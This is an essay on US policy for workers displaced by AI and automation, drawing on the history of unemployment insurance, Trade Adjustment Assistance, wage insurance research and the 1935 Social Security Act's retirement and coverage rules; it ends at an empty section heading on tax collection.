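Someone whose occupation is disappearing loses much more than someone who returns to their old job. Suppose a bookkeeper earning $1,000 a week spends 26 weeks out of work after her firm automates its accounts, and then finds a job at $700 a week. She loses $26,000 in wages while unemployed. The lower pay then costs her $15,600 a year, or $156,000 over ten years. Unemployment insurance at half pay would replace $13,000 of the wages she lost while unemployed, but would not cover the later pay cut.

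Permanent job loss became more common long before AI. *The Role of the Employment Service* (Balducchi, Johnson and Gritz, 1997) dates the change to the late 1970s, when more layoffs became permanent because the jobs no longer existed. A government can offer these workers a public job, more weeks of benefits, training, or a wage supplement if their new job pays less. In 1935 the Committee on Economic Security chose public jobs.

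### The work benefit and the warning from Britain

An insured worker who had used up his cash benefits would receive a certificate for a public job, called the "work benefit", without a means test. But he would have to be dependent on his own earnings, and only one member of a household could hold such a job. These two conditions amounted to a mild test of need. The certificate would also be useful only if there was a project nearby.

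European countries generally kept paying cash after insurance ran out, but funded it from general taxation and applied a means test. The Committee cited Britain's mixture of insurance and relief from 1924 to 1931 as a warning. British workers who had used up their insurance rights could draw "extended benefit" through the same scheme. Unemployment stayed high among miners, shipbuilders and cotton workers throughout the 1920s, so a payment meant for a temporary slump became long-term support. The insurance fund went deep into debt. In 1931 the government cut benefits and made the long-term unemployed pass a household means test.

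Britain's experience is a good argument against paying for long-term support from an insurance fund, but a weaker one against providing that support, because the miners would have needed money whichever account it came from. Paying for the later months out of general taxes would have protected the fund just as effectively as public jobs could. Even the Committee acknowledged that unemployment insurance had survived the Depression in Britain and almost everywhere else.

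The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) has proposed something similar to the work benefit, as part of a separate programme for long-term unemployment. People could choose a public job instead of benefits, perhaps with the Census or in an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme. She considers health insurance the biggest obstacle. To keep their cover, Americans who lose a job often have to pay their former employer's share of the premium as well as their own, which may leave a family on a weekly benefit with little to live on.

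### More weeks of benefits in a recession

Congress never made the work benefit permanent, and it has mostly responded to long-term unemployment by adding weeks of cash benefits. A permanent programme created in 1970 provides 13 or 20 extra weeks in states with high unemployment, and the federal government normally pays half the cost. Under the standard trigger, the share of insured workers drawing benefits must be at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent higher than the average for the same period in the previous two years.

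This second condition works badly when jobs are gone for good, because lasting unemployment becomes the baseline for comparison. If a state's rate rises from 3 percent to 6 percent, the extra weeks begin. If it then stays at 6 percent for two years, it has to reach 7.2 percent for the extra weeks to continue. States can adopt triggers other than the standard one, and some of those avoid the problem.

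Congress has also passed temporary extensions in nearly every recession since 1957. After 2008, workers in the worst-hit states could draw up to 99 weeks of benefits in all, and the extensions supported more than 70 million people, counting workers' families. But the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2024) notes that a partisan dispute caused the extra benefits to lapse at one point when unemployment was nearly 10 percent.

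Congress was much more generous in the pandemic, at first adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits, according to The Hamilton Project's *A Plan to Reform the Unemployment Insurance System in the United States*. It may not do the same if AI removes one occupation at a time, because there might never be a month when the emergency is obvious to everyone.

The economist Jason Furman told Congress that expanded benefits should adjust as the unemployment rate changed (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Unemployment Pandemic*, 2020). This is a good rule for a slump, but a displaced bookkeeper may need other help too, because another 13 weeks of benefits will not bring back demand for bookkeepers.

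### Retraining after 1962

The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 created the first large federal job-training programme. It was originally meant to retrain experienced workers whose skills automation had made obsolete. Applicants had to be unlikely to find suitable full-time work without training, but they did not have to prove why they had lost their jobs. The government paid for the course and a weekly allowance, roughly equal to the state's average unemployment benefit, for up to a year. As unemployment fell in the 1960s, officials turned their attention to young people and the poor, many of whom had never held a steady job.

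It is hard to say how well this worked. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) recounts that early evaluations of job training found little or no effect, but that later economists showed how much the results depended on which untrained workers researchers chose for comparison. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who do not, or have worse prospects. Hyman also cites a later review of 97 evaluations, which concluded that training often looks ineffective at first but has positive effects in the medium term.

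Training also works better if someone helps people choose it. In the mid-to-late 1960s, about 20 percent of new applicants at public employment offices had at least one counselling interview. By the 1990s, according to Balducchi and colleagues, only 3 to 4 percent of registered job seekers received counselling. In *The Employment Service–Unemployment Insurance Partnership*, Balducchi and O'Leary (2018) blame the decline on long-running funding cuts, and cite several studies that found employment services for people on benefits highly cost-effective. Restoring these services is probably the cheapest improvement, although advice cannot help much where there are no jobs.

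### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created another programme in 1962, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. It lasted until 2022. President John F. Kennedy justified it as compensation, arguing that if the nation chose lower tariffs for the general good, the workers harmed should not bear the full cost.

Three or more workers, their union, their employer or a state career centre could apply by petitioning the Department of Labor. An investigator decided, typically within 60 days, whether imports or a move of production abroad had caused the layoffs. From 2002, workers at suppliers and customers of affected firms could qualify too. Approval covered everyone who lost a job at the plant within a period of about three years.

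The benefits were generous by American standards. Approved workers who enrolled in training could draw unemployment benefits for up to three years, including the usual 26 weeks. Between 2001 and 2016 the median recipient got about $15,000 a year in extended benefits and $7,500 a year towards training. But the programme was small, spending $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each. An earlier evaluation estimated that only 25 to 45 percent of the workers offered benefits took them.

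The department assigned similar petitions to different investigators, some of whom approved more than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have quite different chances of approval for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Hyman used this difference, with Census earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers, to estimate the programme's effects.

Trainees gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they studied, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, trainees were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to a different local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

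But the annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman thinks the new skills went out of date, and part of his evidence is that the gains faded only in states where training was short. After counting the cost of training, benefits and lost earnings, he estimates an annual return of between 0 and 9.1 percent, which he considers a lower bound.

An evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found only small effects. It followed workers for four years, and many of its trainees finished their courses when the Great Recession had made jobs scarce. Hyman's design is more convincing, but his sample mainly represents stand-alone factories in rural areas. So retraining can help displaced factory workers, but there is less evidence that it helps accountants or programmers in cities.

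### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in wages. The trade programme offered it to people aged 50 or over as an alternative to training, as a pilot in 2002 and permanently from 2009. It paid half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total, and only to workers whose new job paid $50,000 a year or less. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year.

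Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms that had petitioned for trade assistance. They compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. The two groups should have been much alike, except that only the older one could get wage insurance. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could distort the comparison, so they measured the difference between the same age groups among workers whose petitions the government had rejected, and subtracted it.

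Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed during the first two years. Over four years they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments. That is a large gain, since workers just below the age limit earned an average of only $68,630 over the same period. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Four years after the layoff, the effect on employment had faded to zero.

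Hyman and colleagues calculate that the scheme paid for itself, and rough arithmetic makes this plausible. If income and payroll taxes took a quarter of the extra $18,000, the government would receive $4,500. It would also save about three months of unemployment benefits. The average recipient claimed about $5,600, but many eligible workers claimed nothing, so the average cost per eligible worker was lower.

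Wage insurance did not help people move into growing industries or better firms, as some supporters had hoped. Results from abroad were weaker. A Canadian trial paid 75 percent of the wage loss but had modest effects, partly because people had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. Germany required workers to apply before starting the new job, and few took part. These failures were probably due more to the programs' rules than to the idea of wage insurance, but they show that a badly chosen deadline can easily make a benefit ineffective.

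For older workers, wage insurance may do about as well as training in the long run, as *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) tentatively concludes from Virginia data. Wage insurance is also simpler, because nobody has to predict which occupations will still be hiring in five years.

The American results come from a small programme, though. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, some firms might offer lower wages, knowing that the government would cover half the cut. Workers who returned to work sooner might also take jobs that others would have filled.

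### Proving why a job disappeared

Trade Adjustment Assistance showed how hard it is to make support depend on the cause of a layoff. At first, workers had to show that tariff cuts were the main cause of higher imports and that those imports were the main cause of their job losses. No group passed this test until 1969. Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, but investigators still had to separate the effects of trade from those of automation at the same plant. Even though they could demand confidential records from the firm, their decisions required a good deal of judgment. Hyman's study was possible only because different officials made different decisions about similar workers.

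Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be harder than proving that imports did, because imports pass through customs. A translator whose agency buys an AI system and dismisses her the same week has a clear case. If the agency closes because its clients now use AI themselves, her case is weaker, although she has lost just as much. Employers could also influence the result. Companies filed 36 percent of trade petitions, and Hyman warns that approval could encourage a firm to lay off more people, since the government would then support them.

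Some proposals still base eligibility on the cause of a worker's loss. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would create federal wage insurance for older workers whose pay falls because of AI. The argument for this limit is that it keeps costs down and directs money to people harmed by a particular change. Kennedy's argument about compensation could also apply if the government deliberately encourages AI for the good of the whole country. But investigating the causes of layoffs uses money that could go to benefits.

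Paying all displaced workers on the same terms still seems better, because nobody can predict whom AI will affect. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner argue more generally that economic policies that work in several scenarios are especially valuable when the effects of AI are so uncertain.

A government can still reserve longer support for people who need it by using facts that are easier to check. In 1994 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives approved a Clinton administration plan to do this. After their ordinary benefits ran out, displaced workers could have received up to a year of further support if they had spent at least three years in their last job, or up to six months if they had spent at least one. The plan never became law. Its weakness was that someone who had moved between short contracts would have got little or nothing, however long they had worked in total.

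GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* calls for better measurement of AI's effects, and that measurement could still help a government decide when to expand such support.

### Litan's transition insurance

The economist Robert Litan has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan (2026) now proposes insurance against disruption caused by AI and sets out its cost. The terms below come from his earlier proposals with colleagues at the Brookings Institution, which help explain how this kind of insurance works.

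Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* proposes insurance for full-time workers who permanently lose a job, for any reason, and take a new one at lower pay. The insurance would cover half the loss, up to $10,000 a year, for two years. The bookkeeper who went from $1,000 a week to $700 would get $150 a week, or $15,600 over the two years, raising her weekly income to $850. After that her income would fall back to $700 a week, unless she had gotten a raise or found a better job.

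The limit matters more for people who lose a larger part of their pay. Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2015) gives the example of a worker who goes from $800 a week to $400 and receives $200, the plan's maximum. A programmer who went from $2,500 a week to $1,000 would get the same $200, which is 13 percent of the lost pay.

The table compares what the bookkeeper could receive under each programme, assuming that her state pays half her old wage while she is unemployed.

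| Programme | Main condition | Most she could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unemployment insurance | Out of work and looking for a job | $500 a week for 26 weeks, or $13,000 |
| Standing extended benefits | High and rising unemployment in her state | $500 a week for 13 or 20 more weeks, or $6,500 to $10,000 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance (until 2022) | A layoff caused by trade, and enrolment in training | $500 a week for about 130 more weeks, or $65,000, plus training costs |
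| Wage insurance in the trade programme | A layoff caused by trade, a new job at lower pay, and age 50 or over | $150 a week until the total reached $10,000 |
| Earlier Brookings plan | A permanent layoff for any reason, and a new job at lower pay | $150 a week for two years, or $15,600 |

The Brookings plan would have cost about $3.5 billion a year. For an earlier version in 2001, Kletzer and Litan estimated a cost of $3 billion to $3.5 billion, including health insurance subsidies, even if unemployment rose to around 5 percent. Prices and wages have risen a good deal since then, and AI could displace many more people.

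Suppose two million people a year had to take jobs paying $300 a week less. If payments lasted two years, four million people at a time would receive $7,800 a year each, at a total cost of about $31 billion a year. That is nearly nine times the old estimate, but only about 0.1 percent of U.S. GDP. Wage insurance is cheap because it pays only part of a loss, for a limited time, to people who are already earning.

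For the same reason, it does nothing for people who cannot find a job. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues for helping workers now, even though the speed and scale of job losses are uncertain. Unlike Litan, Equitable Growth focuses on the period before a worker finds a new job, and on gaps in the take-up, size and length of unemployment benefits.

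Whether unemployed people receive benefits also depends heavily on where they live. Equitable Growth reports that the share receiving them rose as high as 88 percent when Congress extended eligibility to self-employed and gig workers in 2020, but the share was 90 percent in California and 25 percent in Florida.

Litan's earlier plans and Equitable Growth's proposals address different parts of the loss, so a government could reasonably adopt both. If it could afford only one at first, it should probably start with better unemployment benefits, because people need money to live on while they look for another job. Wage insurance would then give them more reason to accept a lower-paid job before their benefits ran out. A freelance translator would need different rules because she has no single former wage from which to calculate her loss.

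### Cost, job search and the next round of automation

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon object to the whole approach. They argue that earlier efforts to ease such transitions did little for workers, raised costs for society, and could leave millions of people idle. Some of the evidence supports them. Early training programmes had disappointing results, and a return of between 0 and 9.1 percent on Trade Adjustment Assistance is not a strong reason to spend much more on it.

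But their argument is much weaker against wage insurance, which pays people only if they work and appears to have covered its own cost. Some of the earlier failures also came from poor design. The old trade assistance programme was small, started only after an investigation, and made most people enrol in training to get its best benefits. Jacob Leibenluft, in an analysis of trade assistance cited by the Economic Security Project, concludes that help for workers displaced by AI should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and leave people free to make their own choices.

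Wage insurance might push people into bad jobs, because a subsidy gives them less reason to hold out for a better offer. Hyman and colleagues found no evidence of lower wages in the new jobs, perhaps because workers who stay unemployed longer also tend to get worse offers. That is reassuring for people around 50, but a 30-year-old who gives up a profession too early has more to lose. It would be wise to test the scheme on younger workers before extending it to everyone.

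The hardest problem is that workers may retrain for jobs that also disappear. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common training choices in the trade programme included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. AI can now do much of that work. Medical assistant and nursing aide were also among the most common choices, and that work is probably safer, but few people in 2001 would have guessed which jobs were the better choice.

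Letting people choose between several kinds of help would reduce the damage from a wrong guess. The Century Foundation recommends at least 52 weeks of extended benefits whether or not a displaced worker retrains, and another 52 weeks for those who need to finish a course. Workers could also get help finding a job that uses their existing skills. The benefits of short courses may fade, as Hyman found, but short courses waste less money and time if the occupation disappears.

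If AI took over new jobs as quickly as displaced workers could learn them, wage insurance would have few new wages to top up, and training would mostly delay the next layoff. People would then need a public job or cash that did not depend on finding private work. Well before that point, some workers will be too close to retirement to justify the cost of preparing for another career. The Century Foundation proposes letting some of them use their benefits to support themselves until they can draw a pension.

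## Paying older workers to retire

Supporting a displaced 62-year-old until her pension starts is a kind of early retirement. Some of the people who designed the 1935 pension also saw retirement as a way to open jobs for younger workers. The historian William Graebner argued in *A History of Retirement* (1980) that this aim did much to shape Social Security, and Ciafone largely follows him. If Graebner is right, the Act is a precedent for sharing out scarce jobs as well as for supporting people without work.

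### Evidence that the designers wanted to free jobs

Employers were using pensions to remove older workers well before the Depression. American Heritage's *When Should We Retire?* (2025), whose account is similar to Graebner's, describes elderly government clerks who came to work on crutches or in wheelchairs because they had no pension. In 1920 Congress created a pension for federal employees and made most of them retire at 70, unless their department granted a two-year extension. The commissioner of pensions refused all 88 applications in his own office. He thought younger people could do the work better, and generally for less money at first.

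Graebner's clearest case is the railroads, where seniority rules favoured long-serving men so strongly that younger ones had little chance of keeping a job or winning promotion. In 1934 Congress made railroad workers retire at 65, with extensions up to 70 if the worker and the employer agreed. The Supreme Court struck this law down, and Roosevelt signed a replacement two weeks after the Social Security Act. The new law let people stay past 65 but cut their pension by 6⅔ percent for each extra year, so a man who worked until 70 lost a third of it. Congress did this to open jobs for younger workers, according to *The History and Development of the Social Security Retirement Earnings Test* (DeWitt, 1999).

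Murray Latimer, chairman of the Railroad Retirement Board, helped draft the Social Security pension. In January 1935 he told the House Ways and Means Committee that pensions should be large enough to induce as many older people as possible to leave the labour market. He argued that older jobseekers dragged down everyone's pay because they would take any job at any wage, and that older men with jobs blocked young people's promotion. He thought even the trade unions would gain, because they could stop paying for their own pensions and lower their dues.

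Another drafter, the law and economics professor Barbara Armstrong, gave the most quoted statement of this aim. She told an interviewer in 1965 that the pension was meant to replace an older worker's lost income, but also "to get him out of the labor market". Armstrong was speaking thirty years after the event, and she had been a consultant to the Committee on Economic Security, not a member. DeWitt points out that her 1932 book discussed security in old age for more than 60 pages without mentioning this purpose.

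Roosevelt said in a 1935 radio talk that pensions would help people of retirement age to give up their jobs and so create openings for the younger generation. Senator Wagner, who sponsored the bill, told the Senate that retirement would "make new places for the strong and eager". A 1937 book by the staff of the Committee on Economic Security gave three reasons for helping old people to retire: they had earned a rest, many could no longer work effectively, and an old man who stayed in his job kept a younger one from learning it.

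### Why poverty and cost probably came first

DeWitt, who was the Social Security Administration's historian, accepts most of these quotations but thinks Graebner makes too much of them. Nearly all are about the effect of having pensions at all. They do not show that the drafters chose the details of the scheme to move older workers out of their jobs, and in several respects the scheme was badly suited to doing so.

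Planners expected an average pension of about $17.50 a month when the average wage was about $100, so hardly anyone who wanted to keep working would have retired for the money. The pensions would also have come too late to help anyone looking for work in 1935. Under the original Act, monthly payments were not due to begin until 1942, and Latimer did not expect the plan's full benefits for 15 or 20 years.

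There were also too few older workers to make much difference. In the 1930 census, people aged 65 or over made up 4.5 percent of the workforce, or just under 2.2 million. If all of them had retired and employers had filled every vacancy, fewer than a fifth of the people unemployed in 1932 would have found work. The real number would have been lower, since many of the 2.2 million were farmers or had no job to give up.

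The planners wrote much more about poverty. The Committee on Economic Security's *Old Age Security* (1935), a staff report, noted that nearly 34 percent of old people in Connecticut had no income. It also warned that people who had lost their savings at 40 were unlikely to replace them, so the Depression would keep producing poor pensioners for at least thirty years.

The planners were worried about the cost of looking after them. Latimer expected means-tested pensions to become more expensive as the population aged and as people grew less ashamed of applying. His highest estimate assumed that half of the 17 million people over 65 in 1980 would qualify for $30 a month:

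17,000,000 × ½ × $30 × 12 = $3.06 billion a year

That was more than a third of all taxes American governments collected in 1932. Under contributory insurance, workers and employers would pay for most pensions in advance, and fewer people would need means-tested help. The staff report found that other countries had moved from means-tested pensions to insurance for the same reason, and because people disliked the means test.

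The evidence supports Graebner on a limited point. Several of the designers wanted older people to leave work, and they said so to Congress and the public when it could help sell the plan. But Latimer treated the railroads as a special case, where he said the main purpose of compulsory retirement was safety and efficiency. Congress could write a law that forced older workers out, as it did for the railroads, but it did not write one for the rest of the economy.

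### The retirement test

The retirement test is the part of the Act that looks most like a way to get older workers out of the workforce. Under the 1935 wording, a pensioner lost one month's benefit for each calendar month in which he received wages from "regular employment".

The planners thought the retirement test followed from the idea of insurance. A 66-year-old on full wages has not lost the earnings that the pension insures, just as the owner of an undamaged house has no loss for a fire insurer to cover. The 1937 staff book added an argument about jobs, which DeWitt considers the only explicit argument for the test itself. A worker who could draw a pension on top of his wages could afford to accept lower pay, which would undercut younger workers.

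Congress nearly left the retirement test out of the Act because of a drafting problem. According to Witte's account, quoted in the Social Security Administration's *Research Note #7*, a Mr Beaman, who took part in the House committee's closed sessions, objected that "active employment" needed a definition and then rejected every definition offered. The committee removed the test without realising that this would leave a large deficit in the pension fund. The Senate restored it on the grounds that people with regular jobs did not need a pension and that paying them would cost many millions of dollars. Members of Congress would probably have taken more care over the test if they had been counting on it to create jobs.

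In 1939 Congress defined "retired" as earning less than $15 a month in a covered job, which was between a quarter and a third of full-time pay at the minimum wage. Anyone who earned $15 or more lost the whole pension. Someone with a $25 pension who earned $14 had $39 to live on. If he earned $20, he had only that $20, and he had to earn more than $39 before the extra work left him better off. Wages from jobs outside the scheme did not count, so a retired machinist could work on a farm and keep his pension.

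Pensioners disliked the test, and Congress spent sixty years relaxing it.

| Law | What a pensioner could earn | Age at which the test stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Nothing from regular employment | Never |
| 1939 | Less than $15 a month from covered jobs | Never |
| 1950 | $50 a month | 75 |
| 1954 | $1,200 a year, now counting all jobs | 72 |
| 1972 | A limit that rose with average wages, with $1 of pension lost for every $2 above it | 72 |
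| 1977 | A higher limit from age 65 | 70, from 1983 |
| 1983 | From 1990, $1 lost for every $3 above the limit for people past the normal retirement age | 70 |
| 2000 | Any amount, for people past full retirement age | Full retirement age |

The reasons for these changes varied. Self-employed people who never retired complained that they paid contributions and got nothing back. After the war the country had more use for older workers, and the advisory council of 1948 wrote that the test should not encourage people to give up all gainful work. By 2000 repeal cost little in the long run, because people who postponed their pension were due a larger one, eventually 8 percent more for each year they waited. The Congressional Research Service notes that the repeal applied only above the full retirement age, so people who claim earlier still face a test.

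### Why the age was 65

When Germany adopted its pension law in 1889, the pension age was 70 and Otto von Bismarck was 74, according to the Social Security Administration's *Age 65 Retirement*. Germany lowered the age to 65 in 1916, eighteen years after he died. These dates contradict the claim that Bismarck chose 65 because it was his own age, which is part of a popular story that the Committee copied the number from Germany.

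The Committee on Economic Security chose 65 as the retirement age for practical reasons. About half of the 30 existing state pension schemes used 65 and the rest used 70, while the new railroad scheme used 65. The planners thought 65 more reasonable, and the actuaries then found that a modest payroll tax could support it.

The Committee chose 65 as an age it could afford, although a lower one would have opened more jobs, and this is further evidence of what the planners wanted. The Townsend Plan, which openly aimed to give older people's jobs to the young, would have started at 60. Witte and the Committee estimated that the lower age would have reached about four million more people, many of them still working.

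### What Old-Age Assistance did to work

DeWitt argues that the means-tested pensions were the only part of the Act that could have drawn many older people out of work in the 1930s. In *Government Old-Age Support and Labor Supply*, Fetter and Lockwood (2018) found that these pensions had a very large effect on older people's employment.

By 1940 about 22 percent of people aged 65 or over were receiving Old-Age Assistance. The average payment was $232 a year, a quarter of what a typical wage earner in his early sixties made. States generally reduced the payment by a dollar for every dollar of other income, so earning a little left a recipient no better off. In December 1939 the most generous state spent $13.17 for each elderly resident and the least generous spent $1.01.

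Fetter and Lockwood used these differences to estimate how the pensions affected work. The 1940 census recorded whether each man in the country was working or looking for work, and they compared men aged 55 to 74 in counties on opposite sides of a state border. These men faced similar local economies but different pension rules. Labour force participation followed almost the same path on both sides before 65, then fell more sharply at 65 on the side with more generous pensions, as expected if the pensions led men to stop working.

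A state might have spent more because its old people were poorer, rather than because its rules were more generous. To isolate the differences in rules, Fetter and Lockwood compared what each state's maximum payment would have cost if every state had the same distribution of earnings. They also checked the 1930 census, leaving out states that already had pensions then. The states that were generous in 1940 had shown no unusual drop in work at 65 in 1930, so the later drop was probably not a long-standing local habit.

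"Government Old-Age Support and Labor Supply" (Fetter and Lockwood, 2018) estimates that Old-Age Assistance pensions reduced labour force participation among men aged 65 to 74 by 8.5 percentage points. That is about 60 percent of the fall in this group's participation, from about 65 percent in 1930 to 51 percent in 1940. The effect was similar in places with high and low unemployment.

This was a large change for older men, but it freed few jobs for the unemployed. About 3.2 million men were aged 65 to 74 in 1940, and 8.5 percent of them is roughly 270,000. Only about half of these men left ordinary jobs. The rest had been unemployed or on work relief. That freed roughly 140,000 ordinary jobs when about 8 million people were out of work. Even if employers had filled all of them, unemployment would have fallen by less than 2 percent.

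The men who left mostly had little schooling and poor prospects. Fetter and Lockwood calculate that the average recipient valued a dollar of these pensions about as much as 95 cents that he could have kept while working. Most recipients therefore gave up little that they wanted to keep. This fits DeWitt's view that the pensions let people retire who had wanted to but could not afford it.

### Whether retirement frees jobs

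The case for retiring older workers to make room for younger ones assumes that the economy has a fixed number of jobs. If there were 100 jobs and 105 people who wanted them, five retirements would end unemployment. Economists call this assumption the "lump of labour" and mostly regard it as a fallacy, because the number of jobs depends on how much people spend and what it costs to employ them. Retired workers usually spend less than before, and funding their pensions with a tax on wages makes hiring more expensive.

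The assumption is less foolish in a deep slump. Suppose a factory has enough orders to employ exactly 100 men. When a machinist earning $100 a month retires on a pension of $17.50, the factory hires a younger man, who earns $100 a month instead of collecting relief. Taxpayers or contributors pay only the $17.50. This works only if the employer wants a replacement and the younger man can do the job. Railroads with strict seniority probably came close to meeting both conditions, but a mine that was replacing men with machines did not.

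The most influential evidence against the idea comes from a collection of studies of 12 countries that the economists Jonathan Gruber and David Wise edited in 2010. Several of these countries, including France and Denmark, had encouraged early retirement partly in the hope of helping the young. The researchers tracked employment by age group over several decades and examined how it changed when pension reforms altered the incentives to retire. They found no sign that young people gained when older people left work. If anything, employment among the young and the old tended to rise and fall together.

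A boom creates jobs for everyone, which explains part of that pattern. The researchers tried to adjust for economic conditions, but this is hard to do fully when comparing whole countries. Their results make a large gain for the young unlikely but don't rule out losses in particular firms.

In December 2011, during a debt crisis, the Italian government suddenly raised pension ages, and many people who had been about to retire had to work for several more years. Tito Boeri, Pietro Garibaldi and Espen Moen compared firms that happened to employ many such people with firms that employed very few. They found that the firms with more delayed retirements hired fewer young workers, roughly one fewer for every five older workers who had to stay for an extra year. Nicola Bianchi and coauthors found that younger workers already at the firms also had slower wage growth and fewer promotions, but only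 in firms with limited room for promotion.

A third Italian study, by Francesca Carta, Francesco D'Amuri and Till von Wachter, found the opposite. When the reform increased a firm's older workforce by 10 percent, the firm employed 1.8 percent more young workers. Their explanation would be that experienced and inexperienced staff often need each other, as when a senior engineer supervises juniors. Studies of the same reform disagree, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one estimate.

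The Gruber and Wise results can be true even if delayed retirement blocks younger workers in some firms. A firm with a fixed wage bill and no growth has to save money when people it expected to leave stay on, and not hiring is usually easier than dismissing someone. But a young person it turns away may find work at another firm, and a comparison between firms does not show whether total employment has fallen. The Italian firms also had no warning and were in a weak economy, whereas employers with decades to adjust can expand, reorganise or train people for different work. Blocked promotions also do not add to unemployment, because a worker waiting years for a supervisor's post still has a job.

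### Early retirement as an answer to AI

Early retirement would be a poor way to help young people whom AI may be keeping out of work. A retirement opens a job for them only if the employer still wants a person to do the work. A firm that is automating its accounting may welcome early retirement because it can then leave the job unfilled without dismissing anyone. This would protect some mid-career workers from layoffs but would not help graduates who cannot get a first job.

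The job a retiring worker leaves is also unlikely to suit a young person looking for work. A 22-year-old cannot replace an accountant with 35 years' experience. In the past, the firm might have promoted a manager to the senior post and a junior accountant to the manager's post, then hired a graduate to replace the junior accountant. If AI now does most of the junior work, the firm may not hire the graduate. Early evidence on AI and hiring shows a gap for people in their early twenties in exposed jobs, which is consistent with this problem.

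Paying older workers to retire would be expensive even if it did open jobs for younger ones. If the estimate by Boeri and colleagues works in reverse, five early retirements would lead a firm to hire one more young person. At $30,000 a year for each early pension, the government would pay $150,000 a year for that one job. A full-time public job at $25 an hour would cost $52,000 a year in wages, and the young person would be certain to get it. The comparison is rough because a public job also needs supervision and materials, but these would have to cost almost twice as much as the wages for early retirement to be cheaper.

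The case for an early pension is stronger for older people who have already lost their jobs. A 62-year-old whose occupation has disappeared would not have to leave a job to qualify, and the pension would keep her out of poverty, which was the stronger purpose of the 1935 programme. A government should reduce the pension gradually as she earns more, rather than withdraw it as soon as she earns a small amount, as the 1939 rule did. This would let her take part-time work, and return to full-time work if employers turned out to need her.

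## Deciding who is covered

An early pension helps a displaced 62-year-old only if she has the record of covered work that social insurance requires. A retired bookkeeper probably has one, but a woman who cleaned houses for cash may have worked just as many years and have no record.

The largest gaps in coverage in 1935 came from the law itself, which excluded work on farms and in private homes. Historians still argue about why Congress left this work out.

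### What the Committee proposed and what Congress passed

The Committee on Economic Security recommended old-age insurance for all manual workers, and for other employees earning less than $250 a month, except those who worked for governments or the railroads. It proposed an unemployment tax on firms with four or more employees and opposed exempting particular industries, although it wanted separate national schemes for railroad and maritime workers. It left the self-employed out of both compulsory schemes because it did not yet know how to collect contributions from people not on a payroll.

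Congress considerably narrowed the proposed coverage. The old-age pension and unemployment insurance both excluded farm workers and domestic servants. The pension also excluded casual labourers, merchant seamen and people who worked for charities, schools or churches.

DeWitt (2010) says in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers* that the pension left out about half of the country's workers. He also cites the Committee's estimate of 20.1 million excluded workers, or 41 percent of the workers in the 1930 census, so the true share is somewhat uncertain. His census figures for the two most disputed groups are as follows.

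| Workers in 1930 | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 8,192,181 | 1,987,839 | 291,978 |
| Domestic and personal service | 3,268,725 | 1,576,205 | 197,521 |
| All occupations | 42,584,497 | 5,503,535 | 741,888 |
| Share in the two excluded groups | 27 percent | 65 percent | 66 percent |

Black workers were 2.4 times as likely as white workers to be in one of these groups. But 74 percent of the people in these groups were white, because Black workers made up only about 11 percent of the workforce.

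The table probably overstates how much Congress changed. According to the Social Security Administration's *Statements Giving Reasons Why Certain Groups Were Excluded From Social Security Act*, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau put the number of farm, domestic and casual workers at about 7 million, while the census categories contain 15.5 million people. Much of the difference must be farm owners and tenants, whom the Committee's plan would also have left out. Many Black families in the South farmed as tenants, so even that plan would have missed a large share of them.

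### The case that race was the reason

The sociologist Jill Quadagno argued that Southern planters relied on Black tenants and labourers who had few other ways to make a living. Federal payments would have given these workers money that planters did not control. *Race and the New Deal* (2024), a review of the debate, reports her view that Southern members of Congress were determined to keep federal money from reaching Black workers.

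The political scientist Ira Katznelson defends a similar account in History News Network's *The Blindness of Colorblindness*. The bill covered farm and domestic workers when it reached Congress, but committees whose chairmen came from North Carolina and Mississippi removed them. By his count, 17 of the 33 committee members who shaped the bill came from states with legal segregation. New Deal laws on union rights, minimum wages and maximum hours excluded the same workers.

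That pattern is his best evidence, since the difficulty of collecting a tax cannot explain why a law on union rights excluded farmhands. The number of Southerners among the committee members is weaker evidence. DeWitt finds only 10 among 39 members, and says that other scholars get higher proportions by ignoring Republicans or adding border states. Even the higher proportions show only that Southerners had the power to remove these workers from coverage.

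Katznelson also cites two Virginians, Senator Harry Byrd and Representative Howard Smith, who feared that the bill would interfere with the South's treatment of Black people. But in the memoir DeWitt quotes, Witte connects this fear with Old-Age Assistance. Southern members did not want officials in Washington to withhold money from a state for discriminating against Black applicants. This is good evidence that race helped to weaken the national standards for means-tested pensions, but it is little evidence about old-age insurance, which the states did not run.

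### The case that tax collection was the reason

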